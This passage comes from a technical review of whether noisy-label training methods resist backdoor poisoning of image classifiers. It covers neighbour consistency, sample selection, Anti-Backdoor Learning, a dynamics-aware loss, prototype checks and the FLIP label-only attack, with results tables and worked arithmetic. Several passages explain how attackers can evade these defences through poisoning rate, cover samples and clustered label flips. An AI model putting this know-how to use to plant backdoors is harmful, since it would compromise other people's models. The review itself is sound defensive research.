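Even this overstates what real neighbours contribute, which is small. Most of the 17.5 points came from a weak baseline. In a revised version of the same experiments, ordinary training on clean labels reaches 72.7% instead of 65.8%, and the gain from neighbour consistency on Blue at 40% noise shrinks to 4.7 points (from 55.9% to 60.6%). Label smoothing also reaches 60.6% there. On Red at 40% noise, neighbour consistency reaches 64.6%, slightly above label smoothing (64.2%) and ordinary training (63.0%). On Blue at 80% noise, it falls below ordinary training.

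The CIFAR results support the same conclusion. Iscen added the neighbour term to the stronger version of early-learning regularisation, which changed test accuracy by -0.1 to +1.8 points across twelve noise settings. The largest gain, from 88.9% to 90.7%, came on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. DivideMix did better in that setting, at 91.8%.

The gains on naturally noisy data are modest. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.4% on Clothing1M, a million web photographs of clothes, and from 75.8% to 77.1% on the 50-class version of WebVision. Iscen also claims that the method improves on view consistency, since its best WebVision result (80.5%) exceeds the 79.3% listed for the generalised Jensen-Shannon loss. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neighbour consistency, because the 80.5% also required random colour changes and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.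 Neighbour consistency alone scored 77.1%, below the view-consistency result and no better than mixup alone (77.2%).

After training, Iscen also checked how much probability each network gave to the label in the dataset. Networks trained the ordinary way gave nearly 100% to correct and wrong labels alike. With neighbour consistency, the probability of most wrong labels fell close to zero. At 80% noise on Blue, the probability of the correct labels also fell close to zero, because the network failed to fit them. On Red, however, some mislabelled images kept their wrong label, probably because they share visual patterns with the class they are filed under. The network's features also failed to separate wrongly labelled images from the others with the same label. This matters for backdoors because a trigger is also a shared visual pattern, which an attacker adds on purpose.

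### A worked example of the consistency weight

A simplified illustration shows when neighbours can overrule a label. Suppose that there are only two classes, that the neighbours' average prediction $q$ is a fixed soft target, and that cross-entropy measures the distance both to the given label $y$ and to $q$. Training on the two together is then the same as training on a blend of them, and the loss is lowest when the prediction $p$ equals that blend:

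$$p = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\, q$$

If the neighbours of the truck labelled "deer" give 0.9 to "truck" and 0.1 to "deer", the best prediction for that image gives $0.9\alpha$ to "truck" and $1 - 0.9\alpha$ to "deer". "Truck" has the higher probability once $\alpha$ exceeds $1/1.8$, or about 0.556. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the prediction is still 55% "deer", and at 0.7 it is 63% "truck".

Suppose the neighbours are poisoned too, and give 0.1 to "truck" and 0.9 to "deer". Even at $\alpha = 1$, where the label has no effect, the prediction is 90% "deer", so no consistency weight corrects the label.

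Between these extremes, what matters is how many neighbours support the wrong label. Suppose an image has ten equally similar neighbours, and each gives 0.9 to one class and 0.1 to the other:

| Neighbours favouring the wrong label | Average probability of the true class | Weight needed to correct the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.90 | above 0.556 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.74 | above 0.676 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.58 | above 0.862 |
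| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | none |
| 10 of 10 | 0.10 | none |

The same arithmetic explains how the method can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose a delivery van with the correct label "truck" looks so much like a car that its neighbours give 0.9 to "automobile". The neighbours override its label at the same weight, 0.556. In this illustration, the method cannot distinguish a wrong label surrounded by good examples from a correct label on an unusual image, so a weight that corrects the first also overrides the second.

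The threshold of 0.556 is specific to the simplification. With the published divergence and the neighbours' predictions held fixed, the threshold is 0.477 at $T = 1$ and rises to 0.785 at $T = 2$ because softer predictions exert a weaker pull. During training, the neighbours' predictions also change, and all images share the same parameters. The limit at one half does not depend on the direction of the divergence or on the temperature. If the neighbours favour the wrong class, a larger weight makes the prediction worse.

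### Adding sample selection

Jo-SNC, the system by Sun and colleagues that sorts the training images before it applies consistency terms, scores each label from 0 to 1. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the prediction and the label. An image counts as clean if either of these conditions holds:

- Its own score exceeds a threshold.
- Its ten nearest neighbours all carry the same label as the image, and their average score exceeds the threshold.

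Each class has its own threshold, a running average of the scores in that class. The network then trains on the clean images with their given labels, slightly softened by label smoothing. The other images get new training signals from a "teacher", a running average of the network's past parameters. If an image seems to belong to a known class, its new target emphasises the few classes to which the teacher gives the highest probability. If it seems to belong to none, the network only learns to avoid the class with the lowest teacher probability.

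The neighbour term is nearly the same as Iscen's, but without the temperature. Its neighbours come from a queue of 32,000 stored feature vectors instead of the current batch, and this difference could matter a great deal for backdoors.

Sun and colleagues report the highest accuracy among the methods they compared on nearly every benchmark. On CIFAR-100 with a small seven-layer network, they reached 61.59% under 40% asymmetric noise, compared with 61.16% for the next best method and 27.29% for ordinary training. Under 80% symmetric noise the lead was much larger, at 43.45% against 35.23%. On the 50-class WebVision they reached 82.32%, compared with 80.5% for Iscen using the same type of network. The margins were smaller on other web-collected data, at 86.17% against 84.70% on ANIMAL-10N and 88.02% against 87.50% on Food-101N.

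Little of this comes from the neighbour term. Sun and colleagues removed the parts of the system one at a time on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes serve as images of no known class and half of the remaining labels are randomised:

| Consistency terms, added to the sorting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.75% |
| Neighbour | 57.37% |
| View | 59.66% |
| View and neighbour | 60.79% |
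| View and feature | 61.29% |
| View, neighbour and feature | 62.90% |

The feature term makes the feature vectors of two views of one image similar to each other and different from those of other images. Neighbour consistency adds 0.6 points by itself and 1.6 when the other two terms are present, so it seems to benefit from better features. View consistency adds 2.9 points by itself. Most of the robustness comes from the sorting, since training on the selected clean images alone reached 56.11%, while ordinary training ended near 14%.

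Once a wrong label has been sorted as clean, the neighbour term is probably too weak to correct it. The term has a weight of 0.1 on the CIFAR benchmarks and 0.8 on three web-collected datasets of aircraft, birds and cars. Overruling the label in the worked example would take a weight of $0.556/0.444 = 1.25$ on the same scale. Label smoothing lowers that figure somewhat, but not below the weights used.

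Sun and colleagues warn that accuracy may suffer on datasets where some classes are rare, because images from those classes become hard to tell apart from mislabelled ones.

### Predictions for triggered images

Neither Iscen nor Sun and colleagues tested their methods on a backdoor. The predictions that follow are inferences from how the methods work.

The neighbour term's effect on a poisoned image depends on where the image lies in feature space. For example, a truck image might have a trigger in one corner and the label "deer". If it lies among ordinary trucks, the term pulls the prediction towards "truck", and a large enough weight on the term corrects the label. If it lies among deer, or in a tight group of other triggered images, the term pulls the prediction towards "deer" and strengthens the backdoor.

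The position of a triggered truck image in feature space probably changes during training. Before the network has learned to use the trigger, a small patch should barely affect the features, and the image should resemble other trucks. Once the network has learned that the trigger predicts "deer", the features are likely to represent the trigger strongly, and triggered images can cluster together whatever they show. A long warm-up gives the network time to reach this second state before the neighbour term switches on. A short warm-up therefore looks safer against a trigger, though the features may still be too poor for the neighbours to be of much use.

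The number of poisoned images also matters, because a cluster can only dominate a neighbourhood if enough of its members are in the batch. If an attacker poisons 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images (1%) and the defender uses batches of 256 with $k = 10$, a poisoned image shares its batch with about 2.5 other poisoned images on average, and with five or more only about 11% of the time. Even a perfectly tight cluster therefore usually cannot fill half of the ten places. The label can still be corrected if the other places go to ordinary trucks, although the table above implies a higher weight, but not if they go to deer. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the average is nearly 13 other poisoned images per batch, and five or more are present over 99% of the time.

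A large queue removes this accidental protection. At 1% poisoning, 32,000 stored feature vectors would include about 320 from poisoned images, so all ten nearest neighbours could easily carry the trigger. The sorting in Jo-SNC would then help the attacker, because the ten triggered neighbours all have the label "deer" and the network already predicts "deer" for them. The second condition therefore classifies the poisoned truck as clean even if its own score is too low.

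The neighbour term might interfere even with a clean-label attack. If the attacker's distortion moves a bird image next to frogs, a high weight on the term would pull the prediction away from the correct label "bird" and weaken the link between the trigger and that class. If the trigger instead clusters the distorted birds together, their neighbours are also labelled "bird", so the term reinforces that label.

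### Predictions for label-only flips

Label-only attacks seem easier to defend against, though this too is an inference. A truck relabelled "deer" has no trigger that would place it near other poisoned images. Its neighbours are at first mostly correctly labelled trucks, and the network should predict "truck" for them early in training.

Some theory supports this hope. *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (Gao, Yang and Zhou, 2016) studies the classifier that assigns each example the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours. Under symmetric noise, its error shrinks with more data at the same rate as without noise. Under asymmetric noise, it still classifies most examples correctly; the exceptions are a handful whose labels the noise has made completely misleading. The theory covers random errors and distances that don't depend on the labels, whereas a network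 learns its features partly from the wrong labels.

Suppose an attacker changes 1,500 labels in CIFAR-10, and the network has memorised all of them. If the changes fall evenly on the nine classes other than "deer", about 3% of a truck's neighbours are wrong, and the weight needed to correct the truck's label rises only from 0.556 to 0.573. If all 1,500 fall on trucks, 30% of the neighbours are wrong and the weight must exceed 0.758. Correction is possible in both cases, but the weight needed in the second would also override many more unusual images.

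Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, should be harder to defend because some dogs have cats among their nearest neighbours even when every label is correct. If two of a dog's ten neighbours are cats, correcting a "cat" label on it takes a weight of 0.676, even if the attacker has changed no other image. The same overlap puts correctly labelled dogs at risk, so attacks between similar classes should produce a worse trade-off curve than attacks between dissimilar ones, such as trucks and deer.

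All these figures assume that the flipped images are scattered at random, but an attacker has no reason to scatter them. An algorithm that selects the labels could end up flipping images that lie close together, deliberately producing the handful of misled images that random noise creates by chance. The flips can also reshape the feature space as the network fits them. A measurement described under "Backdoors planted through labels alone" showed that neighbourhoods in a poisoned model's own features are unreliable. A defender could instead look up neighbours in the features of a separate network that never trained on the suspect labels. Those features would contain no trace of the poison in a label-only attack, but a visible trigger could still make images look alike.

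## Noisy-label methods tested on images with triggers

Methods based on the small-loss hypothesis treat the examples that a network fits easily as more likely to be correctly labelled. If a trigger is easier to learn than the object in the picture, these methods count the triggered images among the most reliable. The experiments on this question use sample selection, label smoothing and robust loss functions. None of these is a consistency term, so any conclusion about consistency regularisation is an inference from the results.

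### How quickly a network fits a trigger

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10's training images with nine different attacks, one per training run. In all nine runs, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. The loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs in six runs, including those that used a BadNets patch, a pattern blended into the whole image, and a clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues. Raising the patch attack's poisoning rate from 1% to 5% and then 10% made this loss fall faster.

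The likely reason is that a trigger varies far less from image to image than a truck does. Li, Koren and colleagues conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster, but their figures support this only loosely, because two of the three slower attacks still reached success rates above 99%.

Selecting examples by low loss can increase the proportion of poisoned images. Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 training images carry a trigger and the network has already fitted them all. Discarding the 20% of images with the highest loss then removes 10,000 clean images and no poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

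Abbasi and colleagues nevertheless list this kind of selection among the defences against backdoors. One of their examples is Co-teaching, in which two networks select small-loss training data for each other. When label errors are accidental, the second network can catch mistakes that the first would reinforce, but there is no reason to expect the networks to disagree about a trigger that both learn within two epochs.

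This speed is also a problem for consistency methods that start with a warm-up. If a network learns a patch attack at 10% poisoning in two epochs, Iscen's 50-epoch warm-up on CIFAR-10 would end far too late for the neighbour term to keep the trigger out of the features. This is an inference from two separate experiments, but it supports the earlier prediction that short warm-ups are safer.

### When the network fits clean images first

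Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found that triggered images do not always come first. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with three attacks:

- **Patch:** a 6×6 pattern in the bottom right corner, with the label changed to the target class.
- **AdapBlend:** a blended pattern with changed labels, plus cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.
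- **Frequency:** a high-frequency perturbation added to images of the target class, whose labels stay correct.

They poisoned 5% or 0.3% of the training set (2,500 or 150 images). After ten epochs, they measured how well the loss separated poisoned from clean images using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image has a lower loss than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means that the loss separates them no better than chance.

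For the patch and frequency attacks, the value was above 0.5 at both poisoning rates, though lower at 0.3%. For AdapBlend it was below 0.5 at both rates, so the network was fitting the clean images first. Guo and colleagues attribute this to conflicting labels. The network learns from a poisoned truck image that the pattern means "deer", but learns from cover samples with the same pattern to ignore it and predict the true class. This conflict means the trigger is no longer an easy clue, so the poisoned images become hard examples.

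Cover samples can weaken an attack. When Guo and colleagues added them to the frequency attack, its success rate fell from 99% to 2% at 5% poisoning, and from 69% to 2% at 0.3%. AdapBlend still works with its own cover samples, but its success rates of 82% and 51% are lower than the patch attack's. By comparison, a low poisoning rate barely weakens the patch attack. With only 150 patched images, it still succeeded 99% of the time, at a clean accuracy of 93%.

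Shen and Sanghavi (2019) had also found that networks are more accurate on clean images early in training. Li, Koren and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that study's use of simple BadNets attacks. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own network fitted triggers including a BadNets patch within two epochs.

Poisoned images may be hardest to defend against when the network fits them early but not first. *Adaptively Splitting Dataset*, a defence that Guo and colleagues tested, builds a pool of trusted images from those with the lowest loss, then uses a briefly trained copy of the model to tell hard clean images from poisoned ones. When 5% of images were patched, the pool contained no poisoned images. When 0.3% were patched, it contained 88% of the poisoned images but only half of the clean ones. Random selection would have included about half of the poisoned images.

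### Using low loss to find the poison

Anti-Backdoor Learning turns the small-loss rule around and treats the images with the lowest loss as suspects. It works in three steps:

1. For 20 epochs, train with a loss that stops ordinary images from being fitted too closely. Then isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
2. Train on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy.
3. For 20 epochs, keep training normally on the other images while *raising* the loss on the isolated ones, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and target class.

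The special loss in the first step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy of one example and $\gamma$ is a threshold. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. At the published value of $\gamma = 0.5$, the loss of a clean image hovers around the point where the network gives its label a probability of about 61%. Poisoned images slip below the threshold because their loss falls so quickly.

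Without the threshold, low loss identifies poisoned images poorly. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of images patched, only 26% of the isolated images were poisoned after 20 epochs, compared with 10% for a random choice. By then the network had fitted many clean images too. Any threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 raised the poisoned share of the isolated images to 100%.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent:

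| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Undefended: clean accuracy | Undefended: attack success | Defended: clean accuracy | Defended: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 10% | 85.43 | 100 | 86.11 | 3.04 |
| BadNets patch | 1% | 85.56 | 99.52 | 88.13 | 3.01 |
| Blended pattern | 10% | 84.51 | 100 | 84.06 | 16.23 |
| Blended pattern | 1% | 83.32 | 99.48 | 84.43 | 8.58 |
| Clean-label attack | 10% | 83.43 | 99.83 | 89.03 | 0 |
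| Clean-label attack | 1% | 83.78 | 54.39 | 88.54 | 0 |

The defence seems to improve clean accuracy in most rows, but part of the gain probably comes from data augmentation. Li, Koren and colleagues used crops, flips and Cutout in the second step of the defence. They used no augmentation in the undefended runs because it weakens some triggers. On a training set with no poison, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 89.12% to 88.41%.

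Isolating more images lowers attack success further, but it also makes the network unlearn more clean images. Deleting the isolated images instead of unlearning them requires isolating far more. When Li, Koren and colleagues isolated 20% of the images and retrained from scratch on the rest, the patch attack's success rate fell to 11.21%. When they isolated only 1%, it stayed at 100%, because poisoned images amounting to about 9% of the dataset were still in the training set.

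The defence depends on the network fitting the poisoned images first. Guo and colleagues ran it with 5% of images isolated after ten epochs. It found 95% of the patched images at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 2% (three of 150) at a 0.3% rate. Picking 5% of the dataset at random would have found seven or eight of those 150. Against AdapBlend, the defence found no poisoned images at either rate.

### Flooding and label smoothing

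Two regularisers from outside the backdoor literature resemble parts of this defence. Flooding keeps the training loss from falling to zero by replacing $\ell$ with $|\ell - b| + b$, where $b$ is the level at which the loss should settle. Applied to a single example, it has the same gradient as the threshold loss with $\gamma = b$. As this would suggest, Li, Koren and colleagues got similar results when they swapped one for the other. At $b = 0.5$, flooding isolated the poisoned examples well enough for the rest of the defence to work against four attacks on CIFAR-10, though it left attack success slightly higher for the blended pattern and for Dynamic, whose trigger varies from image to image.

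During the flooding stage, the network learns the trigger faster than it learns anything else, which is why isolation works. The later unlearning step removes the backdoor, so a defender who stopped after flooding should expect it to still work.

Li, Koren and colleagues replaced the threshold loss with label smoothing, training with smoothing values of 0.2 and 0.4 and isolating the images with the most confident predictions. The resulting defence performed much worse against the blended, Dynamic and Trojan attacks (Trojan uses a fixed watermark as its trigger). The researchers suspect that smoothing gives clean and poisoned images similar confidence, and the arithmetic supports this. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.4, the target for the given label is $0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64$, and every other class gets 0.04. A fully fitted image ends up with a confidence near 64% whether it is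 clean or poisoned, so confidence no longer separates the two.

They also tried smoothing as a way to unlearn the backdoor. They isolated 20% of the images, smoothed the labels of those images and trained on the whole dataset again. The table gives the results for a BadNets patch at 10% poisoning, alongside other ways of treating the same isolated images:

| Treatment of the isolated images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
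|---|---|---|
| None (backdoored model) | 85.43% | 100% |
| Smooth their labels | 83.17% | 99.80% |
| Replace each label with a random class | 83.47% | 75.12% |
| Shuffle their labels | 83.76% | 30.23% |
| Relabel them with a model trained on the other images | 84.38% | 21.26% |
| Raise their loss (Anti-Backdoor Learning, 1% isolated) | 86.11% | 3.04% |

Label smoothing lowered clean accuracy by two points and had almost no effect on the backdoor. Attack success depends only on which class the model ranks first, and smoothing leaves the attacker's class as the most probable target. The other label-based treatments change which class is most probable. With accidental label noise on mini-ImageNet, by contrast, label smoothing gave most of the benefit of neighbour consistency.

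Neither experiment tests a defender who trains with smoothed labels from the start. But there is little reason to expect a better result if the network learns the trigger easily.

### Comparing labels with a few trusted images

Guo and colleagues built their own defence from two checks that compare training images with a trusted set of ten clean images per class. The first check closely resembles neighbour consistency. It averages the feature vectors of each class's trusted images into a prototype, assigns every training image to a class by its similarity to the prototypes, and trains only on images whose given label matches that class. A balancing step (optimal transport) spreads the assignments roughly evenly over the classes. Without it, the full defence had 16% clean accuracy and 99% attack success, because early in training nearly all images were closest to the same prototype.

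The second check gives each image a weight between -1 and 1. It computes a score $q_i$ that is high when image $i$ lies close, in feature space, to a trusted image with the same label, and then sets

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_i > \tau \\[4pt] 2\,\dfrac{q_i - q_{\min}}{\tau - q_{\min}} - 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the lowest score in the dataset. The threshold $\tau$ is low enough that 90% of images get full weight. The loss of each image is its cross-entropy times $w_i$, so a negative weight makes the network unlearn the image. Unlearning stops once the network no longer predicts the given label.

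The next table shows the percentage of poisoned images that each method detected. Its second row is a different defence, which flags images whose features change most under augmentation.

| Method | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | AdapBlend, 5% | AdapBlend, 0.3% | Frequency, 5% | Frequency, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss (Anti-Backdoor Learning) | 95 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 1 |
| Unstable features under augmentation | 100 | 100 | 29 | 21 | 30 | 91 |
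| Label disagrees with prototype | 1 | 5 | 98 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from trusted images | 98 | 99 | 99 | 7 | 91 | 97 |
| Prototype and distance combined | 99 | 100 | 96 | 86 | 93 | 93 |

The third row comes closest to testing neighbour consistency on triggered images. The prototype check worked against AdapBlend, in which cover samples delay the learning of the trigger, and the resulting models had over 92% clean accuracy and under 8% attack success. It found almost nothing against the patch, even though its reference points were trusted images rather than possibly poisoned neighbours.

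One plausible explanation is a feedback loop. Early in training the assignments are rough, so about a tenth of the patched images should match their wrong label by chance. At 5% poisoning that's 250 images, more than the 150 that gave the undefended attack a 99% success rate. Training on them teaches the network the trigger, which moves the remaining patched images towards the target class, where they also pass the check.

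Guo and colleagues also ran the prototype check on the patch attack at 5% poisoning with and without cover samples, changing nothing else. The network learned the backdoor only when the cover samples were absent. So the check depends mainly on whether the network learns the trigger before it learns the objects, and less on the trigger's shape. Neighbour consistency depends on the same order, because a triggered truck must lie among other trucks when the term starts to act.

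The second row shows that when Guo and colleagues altered the images, patched images had less stable features than clean ones, but images with blended or frequency triggers did not. The 91% in the last column is misleading because the method also flagged 80% of the clean images. A view-consistency term should therefore act more strongly on patched images than on images with a trigger spread over the whole picture, as the crop arithmetic also suggested. *Mellivora Capensis* found that most triggered images kept their predicted class, which is compatible with this because features can change considerably before the predicted class does.

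The distance check also failed against AdapBlend at a 0.3% poisoning rate, where it missed 93% of the poisoned images. The trained model had an attack success rate above 82%, compared with 51% for an undefended model. The check clearly didn't help, but it may not have caused the increase, because the training recipes may differ.

Combining the checks brought attack success below 2% for all three attacks at both poisoning rates, with clean accuracy above 91%. On ImageNet with the patch, attack success fell from 97% to 1%, while clean accuracy fell from 67% to 66%.

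In their tuning experiments on the patch at 5% poisoning, changing the defence's settings lowered clean accuracy but left attack success at 1%. Clean accuracy was 92% with the published settings, 87% with one trusted image per class instead of ten, and 85% with a threshold that gave almost no image full weight. It fell to 67% when the defence decided each image's class from one augmented copy instead of by a vote over six.

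Guo and colleagues then used full knowledge of their own defence to design an attack against it, which succeeded 66% of the time. But the same trigger also succeeded 64% of the time when the defended model had trained on clean data, so poisoning added about two percentage points. The trigger works mostly as an adversarial example, a perturbation that fools a classifier even without poisoning. Without the comparison to clean training data, the 66% success rate would look like a serious failure of the defence.

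### Turning a backdoor back into label noise

Liu (2022), in a doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, approaches the problem from the other side. If noisy-label methods fail because the trigger makes a wrong label easy to fit, then removing the trigger's influence should leave an ordinary wrong label, which those methods can handle. Liu's meta-algorithm exploits this connection by combining an existing noisy-label algorithm with adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst small change to each image. The ordinary loss becomes

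$$\ell_\epsilon(x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that training considers.

A short argument shows why this could work. Let $x$ be a truck, $t$ the change that the trigger makes to it, and "deer" the attacker's label. If the trigger is small enough to fit within the budget, then one of the changes that training considers is $\delta = -t$, which removes the trigger. Therefore

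$$\ell_\epsilon(x+t,\ \text{deer}) \;\ge\; \ell\big(f(x),\ \text{deer}\big)$$

Recognising the trigger is no longer enough for the network to reach a low loss on the poisoned image. It would also have to classify the plain truck as a deer, which is difficult to learn alongside thousands of correctly labelled trucks. The poisoned image becomes a hard example again, and a small-loss rule can discard it.

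Adversarial training isn't enough by itself, because the label is still wrong and a large network may eventually memorise it.

The inequality's main weakness is that it only covers triggers that stay within a perturbation budget. A common budget for CIFAR-10 lets each pixel change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. A white patch on a dark background changes its pixels by up to 100%. Even a pattern blended in at 10% opacity can change a pixel by 10%, about three times the budget. The inequality guarantees nothing for those triggers, although training might still weaken the backdoor somewhat.

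*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* finds that adversarial training with the usual perturbations works only against certain trigger patterns, and that its effectiveness depends on the type and budget of the perturbations. It recommends relaxed perturbations and a composite form of adversarial training. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess which perturbations to cover, and a larger budget usually lowers clean accuracy.

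### A loss function that changes during training

The most encouraging result for a pure noisy-label method comes from Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise*. Their starting point is generalised cross-entropy, which for a given label with predicted probability $p$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at $q = 1$ it is the mean absolute error. Its gradient is $p^{\,q-1}$ times the gradient of $-p$, so $q$ controls how much a badly fitting label counts:

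| Loss | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| $q = 0.6$ | 6.3 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| $q = 0.7$ | 4.0 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| $q = 1.5$ | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

Earlier methods keep $q$ fixed throughout training. Li, Xia and colleagues raise it steadily, typically from about 0.6 to 1.5, so that the network learns quickly at first and is then less and less influenced by labels to which it assigns low probability. With those values, $q$ passes 1 after 44% of training, and from then on images that already fit their labels count for more than images that don't. The method also adds a bootstrapping term late in training, which encourages the network to predict classes other than the given labels for some images.

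On CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, accuracy varied by only about one point as the starting value went from 0.55 to 0.65. Generalised cross-entropy with a fixed $q$ was much more sensitive.

To test backdoor robustness, Li, Xia and colleagues poisoned 100 training images, or 0.2% of the dataset. On CIFAR-100 with a local trigger, attack success was close to 100% under both cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy, and 0% under the new loss. So one noisy-label loss can stop a backdoor completely while an apparently similar loss from the same family fails to.

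The gradients may explain this result. With so few poisoned images, the network may not have learned the trigger by the time $q$ is large. If a poisoned image's label still has a probability of 1% at that point, its multiplier is one thousandth of what it would be under cross-entropy, and the network never learns the trigger. Generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$ only reduces the multiplier from 100 to 4, which delays learning of the trigger but does not prevent it. The bootstrapping term could also be responsible.

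If this explanation is right, the loss should fail at high poisoning rates, where the network can learn the trigger by the second epoch. The images with the trigger would then be among the well-fitted ones, which the later stage of training protects.

### Poisoning rate, trigger strength and training length

Differences in poisoning rate explain much of the disagreement between these results. At 5% or 10%, a network usually fits a patch before anything else, so methods that treat low-loss images as clean keep the poison, while Anti-Backdoor Learning detects it. At 0.2% or 0.3%, the patch is less clearly fitted first, so Anti-Backdoor Learning misses the poison, and a loss that resists fitting late in training may block it. Li, Koren and colleagues varied the rate with the trigger held fixed, as did Guo and colleagues, and both groups found that a network fits poisoned images relatively faster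 at higher rates.

Anti-Backdoor Learning worked at a poisoning rate of 1% in experiments by Li, Koren and colleagues, and failed at 0.3% in experiments by Guo and colleagues. The two groups also used different networks, learning rates, isolation shares and numbers of epochs before isolation, so it is hard to tell at what rate the method starts to fail.

The evidence on trigger strength is weaker. Comparing nine attacks at the same poisoning rate doesn't isolate strength, because the attacks also differ in whether they change labels and in how much of the image they cover. A cleaner test would vary the opacity of a single blended pattern.

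Training length has received the least attention. Li, Koren and colleagues varied the epoch at which their defence isolates suspected poisoned images from 10 to 40, and the patch attack's success rate rose only from 1.12% to 4.05%. But their threshold loss is designed to preserve the gap between clean and poisoned images, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary noisy-label methods, where the gap closes as training continues.

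Consistency regularisation is more promising at low poisoning rates. It mainly resists late memorisation, so it should work best when there are few poisoned images and the network learns the trigger late. Attackers have good reason to poison few images, since 150 were enough for a 99% success rate. An attacker who expects the consistency term could poison more images so that the network learns the trigger sooner, but the poisoned images would then be easier to find by their low loss. Training with the same patch at poisoning rates of 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 10%, with and without the term, would show whether it forces attackers to choose between a trigger that the term suppresses and poison that is easier to detect.

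## Backdoors planted through labels alone

Methods built for noisy labels have so far had mostly disappointing results against label-only attacks. These attacks should be the backdoors they handle best, because the images are unchanged and the poison is simply label noise. Five such methods failed against a recent label-only attack, and a network that trains on the flipped labels can learn features in which those labels look normal.

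### How FLIP selects labels

To make training on wrong labels imitate training on triggered images, Jha and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train "expert" networks on a dataset that includes triggered images with the target label, and save their parameters along the way.
2. Search for soft labels (probabilities over all classes) for the unaltered images, such that a training step on them changes the parameters almost as a step on the triggered images would.
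3. Find the images for which the search most strongly prefers a wrong class to the correct one, and change their labels to that class.

The table gives the attacker's curve for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the source class and "deer" as the target. The trigger is a sinusoidal pattern of faint stripes that changes each pixel by at most 6 out of 255. For comparison, the last two columns give the results when the attacker relabels randomly chosen trucks. All rates are in per cent.

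| Changed labels | FLIP: clean accuracy | FLIP: attack success | Random trucks: clean accuracy | Random trucks: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 150 | 92.26 | 12.4 | – | – |
| 300 | 92.09 | 54.9 | – | – |
| 500 | 91.73 | 87.2 | 91.71 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 90.68 | 99.4 | 90.95 | 16.2 |
| 1,500 | 89.87 | 99.8 | 90.04 | 23.0 |
| 5,000 | – | – | 82.97 | 94.9 |

At the same number of changed labels, both methods lower clean accuracy by about the same amount, but FLIP's backdoor is far stronger. In the last row, all 5,000 of CIFAR-10's training trucks were labelled "deer", so the network presumably classifies most trucks as deer with or without the trigger, and the 94.9% doesn't really reflect a backdoor. This would also explain why the network's clean accuracy is 9.4 points lower than with no changed labels, since trucks make up 10% of the test set.

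FLIP may leave a smaller trace of the same kind. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of its 1,500 label flips were on truck images, about a quarter of the class. The 2.5-point loss in clean accuracy corresponds to about 250 test images. If most of those are trucks, the network misclassifies roughly a quarter of ordinary trucks, which a defender could notice by checking the accuracy of each class.

Attack success depends heavily on the trigger. With 300 changed labels, a patch in all four corners reached 95.3% attack success, while a trigger of three altered pixels reached 6.0%. With 1,500 changed labels, the three-pixel trigger still reached only 29.9%. FLIP also requires the attacker to know most of the training images. With 1,500 changed labels, an attacker who knew 20% of the images got 21.8% attack success, compared with 74.1% for one who knew 40%.

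### Defences that search for outliers

Jha and colleagues tested three defences, none of which is a noisy-label method. Each trains a network on the poisoned data, uses the network's features to find unusual images, deletes those images and trains again. One clusters the features with k-means, and another looks for outliers along the direction in which the features vary most. The third, SPECTRE, uses statistics that outliers cannot easily distort to estimate how features normally vary within each labelled class, then deletes the images that deviate most.

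SPECTRE was the only defence that worked. With 1,000 flips and the sinusoidal trigger, attack success was 96.3% after clustering and 98.4% after the main-direction method. SPECTRE lowered it to 1.3% and raised clean accuracy from 90.68% to 92.06%. With 1,500 flips, attack success after SPECTRE was 1.7% and clean accuracy was 91.47%. Jha and colleagues therefore recommend SPECTRE even to users who trust their images.

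### Poison that passes through distillation

In knowledge distillation, an attacker who controls the teacher also controls the student's labels. However, an ordinary backdoored teacher does little harm when the distillation images are clean. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, attack success rates were above 99% for such teachers but only 0.2% for students trained on their predictions for clean images. This is probably because the distillation images don't contain the trigger, so the teacher's predictions carry almost no information about it.

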